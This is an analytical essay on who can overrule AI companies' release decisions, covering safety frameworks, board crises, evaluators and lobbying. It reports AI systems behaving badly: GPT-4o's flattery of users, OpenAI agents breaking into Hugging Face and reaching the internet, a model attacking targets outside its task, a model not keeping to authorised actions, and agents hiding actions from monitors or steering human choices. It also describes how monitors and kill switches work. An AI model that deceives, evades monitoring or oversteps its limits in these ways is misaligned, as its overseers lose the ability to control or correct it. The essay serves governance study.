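| What triggers safeguards | High or Critical capability | Capability thresholds | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert thresholds |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Staff and outside experts | Internal safety and responsibility councils |
| Who can say no | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate corporate governance function" |
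| Who checks the decision | The board, which may reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which hear of it before release | Not specified |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, shares the final decision and so has more formal power than OpenAI's advisers. Google DeepMind is the vaguest about who decides, so it is harder for outsiders to know whom to persuade. None of the three companies lets an outside tester block a release.

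### An update that felt slightly off

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and they soon posted examples of it praising plainly bad plans.

OpenAI explained its decision to launch the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test to confirm this. It launched the update because of the users' reaction, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day.

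The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward a model for pleasing people, and the trial then measured whether users liked the result. The testers' unease was the only evidence that did not depend on the model's popularity with users.

The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, would not have helped, because a flattering chatbot falls far short of its definition of severe harm. OpenAI later promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a launch even when the numbers look good, and to give more weight to what testers notice in conversation.

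### The teleconference before Challenger

On 27 January 1986, the evening before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA by teleconference to wait. They had not quantified the risk. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the boosters, and the forecast was for a freezing night. The worst leak of hot gas past a ring had occurred on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature.

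NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, and that Thiokol had little test data on cold rings. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

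Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when they normally had to prove that a launch was safe. He could not quantify the danger and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". There was so little evidence about cold weather that whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

The engineers also had better evidence than they showed. Their charts of past damage left out the flights that had no damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at every flight and found damage after all the launches below 61°F but only four of the 21 warmer ones.

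In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. For years, engineers and managers had found damaged rings after flights, studied them and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each decision made the next one easier, a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA's culture also required figures from anyone who challenged an accepted conclusion. In her account, people screened out the warning that night by following the rules. The senior officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument.

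Her critics think this account blames the managers too little. The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that she had used culture to explain the decision instead of power. In his view, the managers overruled the engineers because they could. The presidential commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its advice to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, also stresses pressure from NASA in *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009).

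Vaughan's account better explains why NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings for years, while her critics better explain the private vote. If Vaughan is right, an AI company should delay a launch until someone has investigated a tester's doubts, even if the tester has no numbers to support them. If Perrow is right, testers also need a vote, or a way to reach someone senior to the managers who want to launch.

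### Two pauses and a restricted release

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its own agents broke into Hugging Face. The pause included some training for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI used the time to improve monitoring and isolate its training systems from other networks. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger training runs, one of which restarted on 28 August.

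On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding and the break-in as the two developments that made better safeguards urgent. The company began to rewrite its framework and, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), moved resources towards safety. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

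On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model. In tests by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack on the computer running it. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and two days later its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with other defenders to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

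It is doubtful whether OpenAI did everything its 2025 framework required. The framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The company stopped some training, but it continued other work under stricter controls and was still rewriting the framework in August.

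*Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, although automated filters and monitoring provide further protection. OpenAI doesn't give a figure that the safeguards had to reach, so the company, which wanted to launch the model, relied on its own judgement of what was "sufficient".

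Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting security systems within reach. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never tried. But the UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in its own simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows how often the released model would behave this way with its safeguards on. Together they show that the company's claim about better behaviour depended heavily on the choice of test.

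The September pause began with a smaller incident on the 20th, when a research model in training reached an outside chatbot by using a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

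OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. It set teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems, and some found ways to reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

### The model that OpenAI held back

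During the September pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This problem was more about the model's behavior than its capabilities. The framework's thresholds are based on capability, but its safeguards can depend on a model following instructions. If an update makes the model less likely to follow them, safeguards that were adequate for the previous version may no longer be adequate.

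Unlike with GPT-4o, a bad test result stopped the release this time, which is encouraging. This may be partly because the concern came from formal tests rather than an impression. But OpenAI was also under far more pressure in September 2026, after a break-in, two pauses and a lot of bad publicity, so we can't conclude from this comparison that its ordinary process had become more cautious.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The burden of proof would then shift to the people who want to continue, who would have to show that it is safe. Boisjoly thought NASA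 had abandoned that rule. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

The public learned only on 23 October that OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported flaws they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

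In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out controls for research, internal use and public release. The company accepts that its safety cases will slow releases. Frontier models in training no longer have live internet access, and a new "Control Room" system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide to give the order. If they spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

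### Promises that depend on rivals

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Suppose two companies, Ardent and Brightwell, both follow this rule and count three months as a significant lead. Ardent is one month ahead. Each then finds that its next model is too dangerous for its current safeguards. Ardent continues because its lead is too small, and Brightwell continues because it is behind. Neither has broken its promise, even if each would have preferred that both stop.

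The rule is weak even when one company is well ahead. If Ardent leads by five months and Brightwell keeps working at the same pace, Ardent's lead falls to three months after a two-month pause, and its promise then lapses. In general,

longest promised pause = current lead − lead that counts as significant

so if the missing safeguards take six months to build, Ardent needs a lead of nine months to finish them. Brightwell's promise never takes effect while it is behind. Outsiders would also struggle to show that either company had broken the rule, because each judges its own lead.

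Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping would not help anyone. The company also argued that tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company acting alone could meet some of the old policy's higher requirements. Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed a draft, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that triggers an alarm.

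Anthropic's argument is strongest for dangers that will arise whichever company builds the model. If any developer's next model could help terrorists make a weapon, one developer's pause may delay the danger only slightly. The argument is weaker for dangers inside a single company. OpenAI's pauses gave it time to stop its own agents from breaking out, which was useful whatever its rivals were doing. But the pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days, so they don't show that a company would accept a pause of six months.

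The other two companies have also made their safeguards partly dependent on what rivals do. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

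That last condition sets only a low minimum, because the least careful company could affect the safeguards of a much more careful one. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 4, OpenAI could go down to 5. If another company then released a similar model with safeguards rated 1, OpenAI could go down to 2, provided it met the other conditions.

A shared rule would avoid some of this. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass people, and asked developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. The aim is to keep cautious companies from losing business to reckless ones, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Ardent and Brightwell could both stop under such a rule, but only if each could check that the other had stopped.

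### When AI agents take over the work

People still make the final decisions in these cases, but AI agents increasingly do the work that leads up to them. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, distinguish between delegating research to AI agents, delegating the review of that research, and delegating decisions about it.

AI companies have gone furthest in handing the research itself to AI. Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code added to its main codebase. It estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, meaning it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve the result. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

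Agents also do most of the reviewing. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. This could be adequate if the monitors reliably pick the worst cases, but they can miss things, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of how well its human reviewers catch problems. At their usual rate, the reviewers would need nearly two years to read 5,000 flagged records from a single incident, although they could presumably speed up in an emergency.

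People still set the broad direction of research and decide on major training runs and releases. As agents get faster, the pressure to hand these decisions over to them grows, particularly at companies racing a rival. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are work that agents can do and 20 are human decisions. Removing the human decisions would save a fifth of the time. If agents become ten times as fast, their work takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so removing the human decisions would save more than two-thirds of the time.

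A human signature may also mean little if an AI agent has prepared the options. In 86 per cent of cases in one trial by Anthropic researchers, people chose the option that their agent had secretly been told to favour. Pistillo and colleagues' account of the trial doesn't give the rate for people without such an agent, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. Larkfield's chief executive approved a single proposal in four minutes, and her signature wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had chosen what to leave out of it.

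Apollo's researchers want a US government standard for what companies must disclose about human oversight of AI agents' decisions. Companies would list the decisions they reserve for people and report any that an agent made anyway. They would also plant faulty proposals among those that agents send for approval, and report how many of the faulty ones people reject. American airport security uses a similar test, in which screeners see images of fake weapons on their X-ray machines. People may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results would probably overstate how well they normally check proposals, but would still be more informative than a list of reserved decisions.

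Outside checks have so far depended on what companies agree to show. In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. That month, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that it was considering whether to require human review and approval of certain decisions, which it has not yet specified.

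## Who can overrule a company's leaders

The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic make or share the final decision to release a model, but they depend on other people's money and work. Directors can dismiss them, staff can leave, customers can cancel, and courts can give them orders. Some of these people can't use their legal right to overrule a chief executive without wrecking the company, while others get their way without having that right.

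### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI through a board of six. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the seats. The other three directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman at a virtual meeting, and Brockman quit in protest (Fortune, 2024). All four votes were needed, because three out of six would not have been a majority. The directors told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever later testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. The directors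 seem to have prepared their case against Altman much more carefully than the days after his dismissal.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Late on Sunday the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America (2024). On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors resigned.

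OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after his dismissal. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. GeekWire reports that they found the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the directors had acted in good faith but had not anticipated some of the instability that followed. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Altman was back in charge by then.

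The summary attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly withheld information and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Distrust and safety concerns are related, however, because directors can't supervise safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

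The board clearly had the right to dismiss Altman. But in Bachrach and Baratz's terms, power depends on what the other side fears losing. By Monday Altman had another job, and the staff could, by leaving, take away nearly everything that made OpenAI worth controlling.

Their threat was believable largely because they could move to Microsoft together. An employee who resigns alone gives up colleagues, computing power and valuable shares, but gives up much less if everyone moves to a rich company with its own data centres. The letter showed each employee that the others were willing to go. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without him. Their signatures are therefore poor evidence of whether they thought he was honest.

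Suppose a director values OpenAI under Altman at 5, OpenAI under a better chief executive at 8, and OpenAI without its staff at 0. Dismissing him is worthwhile only if the chance that the staff stay is more than 62.5 per cent (5 ÷ 8). By Monday, about 91 per cent of the staff had signed a letter saying they might leave.

A director who cared only about OpenAI's mission might not value an empty company at 0. Toner reportedly told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission of benefiting humanity. If such a director valued an empty company at 5 or more, the staff's threat to leave would not have swayed her. But the staff would have kept building AI at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, so even a director who cared only about safety had a good reason to back down.

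The directors might have done better if they had published their reasons, chosen a permanent successor beforehand and spoken to Microsoft before Friday. They might still have lost, because the staff would still have had most of their reasons for leaving.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

The crisis started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a *public benefit corporation* (PBC), a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business and can appoint and remove its directors.

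OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to challenge the plan in court. This gave them leverage, and they negotiated several conditions:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits, under the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).
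- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* explains.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
- The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings and receives all the safety information its directors get, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports.
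- The attorneys general get 21 days' notice before anyone restricts the Foundation's rights over the company. *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* adds that the Foundation's directors must meet their offices twice a year, and the company's senior people four times.

The power to halt a release is narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive, but the committee could use it with much less risk, because few employees would leave over a month's delay to a launch. It could also use this power more than once, whereas the directors in 2023 relied on a single vote to dismiss the chief executive.

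The main weakness is that most of the Foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board, so they could end up reviewing their own decisions. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit did try once, in 2023, but failed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a useful test for such arrangements. Companies would show that someone has used a power to stop or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that nobody has.

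The attorneys general also kept the right to go to court. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued both OpenAI and the Foundation that is supposed to oversee it. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

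An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court had ruled on the claims when the state filed them.

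Bonta based the case on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Those laws apply to any business, so he could probably have sued without the 2025 agreement. He also needed subpoenas to ask about the incidents, which suggests that his office hadn't learned everything it wanted to know from the regular meetings.

He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by the company and one by the Foundation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. More importantly, he is asking for a court order to change how OpenAI operates. A judge could enforce that order even if the chief executive disagreed, but the state filed its case four months after the break-in, and a final ruling could take years.

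### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, power over its board early on. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors in consultation with it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describe three main groups with votes, based on the company's 2026 filings for its planned share sale.

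| Who votes | What they control | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The trust, with one Class T share | The election and removal of a majority of directors | Dismiss the chief executive directly |
| The seven founders, with one Class F share | 50.1 per cent of votes on general matters, including the other directors | Elect the trust's directors |
| Holders of Class A shares, including the public | The other 49.9 per cent | Outvote the founders' share |

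To replace Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the trustees would first have to appoint directors willing to do it. The founders have more votes than the table shows, because together they also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options.

Stockholders can change the trust too. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* puts the threshold from November 2025 at 85 per cent of voting power. Anthropic may have changed this rule for the share sale.

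If the 85 per cent rule still applied and counted the founders' special share, the founders could block any amendment. To pass one, they would also need 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders could therefore protect the trust from an amendment that every other investor supported, or supply 50.1 of the 85 points needed to weaken it. Anthropic designed the structure to resist pressure from investors, but under this rule those investors' votes would be the trust's main protection against the founders.

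If the trust tried to remove Amodei, the other founders and many employees might leave with him, a problem OpenAI's board also faced in 2023. Anthropic's seven founders have already left one company together, when they quit OpenAI in 2020. The trustees' best chance to influence the company probably comes earlier, when they can choose directors who will ask hard questions and insist on answers. However, Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, will sit on the board's nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic can appoint her because the trust's control of the board exempts the company from a Nasdaq rule requiring the committee to be independent.

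### Staff who refuse, resign or report

Staff can overrule a company's board, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to keep their chief executive. Staff have also tried to stop their executives. In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter against it in spring 2018, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

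The protest very probably caused that decision, because Google's managers had hoped for more defence work. But the Pentagon gave the work to other companies and later made Maven a permanent programme. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. For several years the employees changed what their own company did, but they had much less effect on what the military could do.

The effect of "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 staff letter, is harder to judge. Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* two months later, and Altman publicly agreed with him. The similar titles suggest that the letter had some influence, but the Hugging Face break-in became public in the same month and would have put pressure on both men anyway.

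Days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he trained models, and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast him with Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of Anthropic's alignment methods. Hubinger publicly put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, but stayed at the company. Coxon's resignation got attention but removed a critic from the company's meetings. Anthropic was probably already planning its new commitments when he resigned, because the essay came so soon afterwards.

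Exit agreements can discourage departing employees from warning the public. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had refused to sign. Within about a week OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company had already been changing its exit paperwork, so the story may only have sped up the change for people leaving later. It probably did more for those who had already signed.

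California's SB 53 now protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, the federal government or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the break-in. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

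Inside information has the most effect when it reaches someone with the power to act on it. In California's complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Unlike the employees, he can ask a judge to order changes.

### The state as a customer

A large customer can also try to overrule a company's leaders by threatening to take its business elsewhere. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic barred the military from using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

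On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* mentions that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws. The government normally uses such powers against suppliers it suspects of serving a foreign adversary. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department that night and said its contract had limits similar to Anthropic's.

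Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the sanctions, after finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other sanction while it considered the case. Neither of these early rulings settled how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that refuses its terms.

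The department had far more power over Anthropic as a government body than as a buyer. The contract's full $200 million would have been little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, which were about $16 billion, according to NDTV Profit. The sanctions were a much bigger threat because they could also scare away defence contractors and other customers.

It used that power to try to remove limits on AI, and Anthropic's leaders resisted. A different administration could use contracts to demand stricter safety testing, but in either case a customer that accounts for a small share of a company's sales can rarely force it to change. Several companies sell similar models, so the department could turn to OpenAI, and Anthropic's refusal may have done little to restrict the military unless OpenAI's limits prove as strict in practice.

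### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These *embedded evaluators* would work inside a company for months and see how it trains and monitors its models. Outside testers usually see only a model close to release. METR's investigators had just six days on site at OpenAI after the July break-in, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

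The two companies at first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic became more open as talks continued. By 15 October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR can publicly question these without revealing what was redacted. METR may need that right, because Anthropic redacted much of the decisive evidence from its November assessment.

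On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements vary widely, as do those at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Task | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
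| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Needs confirmation before publishing what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers a single run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only internally |
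| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement that places six people at OpenAI for four months and limits what they can publish. Suppose an engineer tells them that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. They can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if they find independent evidence, such as computer logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that it declined and explain how this limits their conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

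OpenAI gives evaluators much less access than its employees have. Evaluators can't read its internal Slack messages and can freely interview only approved staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, recalled asking colleagues why they were negotiating over access that Altman had already promised. Zvi welcomes the agreements but notes that none of them covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

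Both companies choose their evaluators, which threatens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Yet Anthropic directly pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had warned against such commercial ties in an open letter, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Gujarat factory audits suggest the warning was sensible. METR, a nonprofit, has less to lose from an unwelcome report, but it could still lose its access.

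None of the announced agreements lets an evaluator stop training or block a release. Evaluators can inform people who have that power, including Kolter's committee and the courts, but the effect depends heavily on timing. A report published three months after a launch might help a prosecutor, but the same findings could lead the committee to delay the launch if its members saw them a week beforehand.

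OpenAI could easily arrange this by sending the committee unredacted findings before each major release, since Kolter is already entitled to the safety information that the company's directors receive. Transluce's next assessment, planned for early 2027, would come closest to the release decision because it is due to cover how test results affect which models OpenAI releases.

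## What money, lobbying and public opinion change

Voters, donors and companies try to influence the governments that could overrule an AI developer's leaders. Anyone can look up what a company spent on lobbying and whether it got the law it wanted, but it is much harder to tell whether the spending changed the result. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them, and politicians may do what voters want because they themselves want the same thing.

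### Whose views American policy follows

The best-known attempt to separate these influences covers 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), took survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change, and checked whether the government made it within four years. They estimated support among people with middle incomes (the 50th percentile) and among affluent people (the 90th). They also measured the position of powerful interest groups as

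ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

with mild positions counting half. The logarithms make a second group on one side matter more than an eleventh.

Middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared. A proposal had roughly a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or many middle-income citizens wanted it. But if support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Interest groups had a similar effect. Existing policy also tended to persist, since even changes that 80 per cent of the public wanted happened only about 43 per cent of the time.

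The "affluent" people in Gilens and Page's data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, although the results prompted headlines about American oligarchy. Gilens and Page argue that the truly rich probably have even more influence, but they could not test this. Affluent and middle-income people also wanted much the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose preferences officials were following.

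Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to count how often each group got its way. Majorities of the affluent and the middle agreed on 89.6 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the affluent wanted and 26 per cent of those that only the middle wanted, a gap barely small enough to be due to chance. But counting majorities treats 51 per cent support the same as 90 per cent, so it can miss some of the influence that Gilens and Page were measuring.

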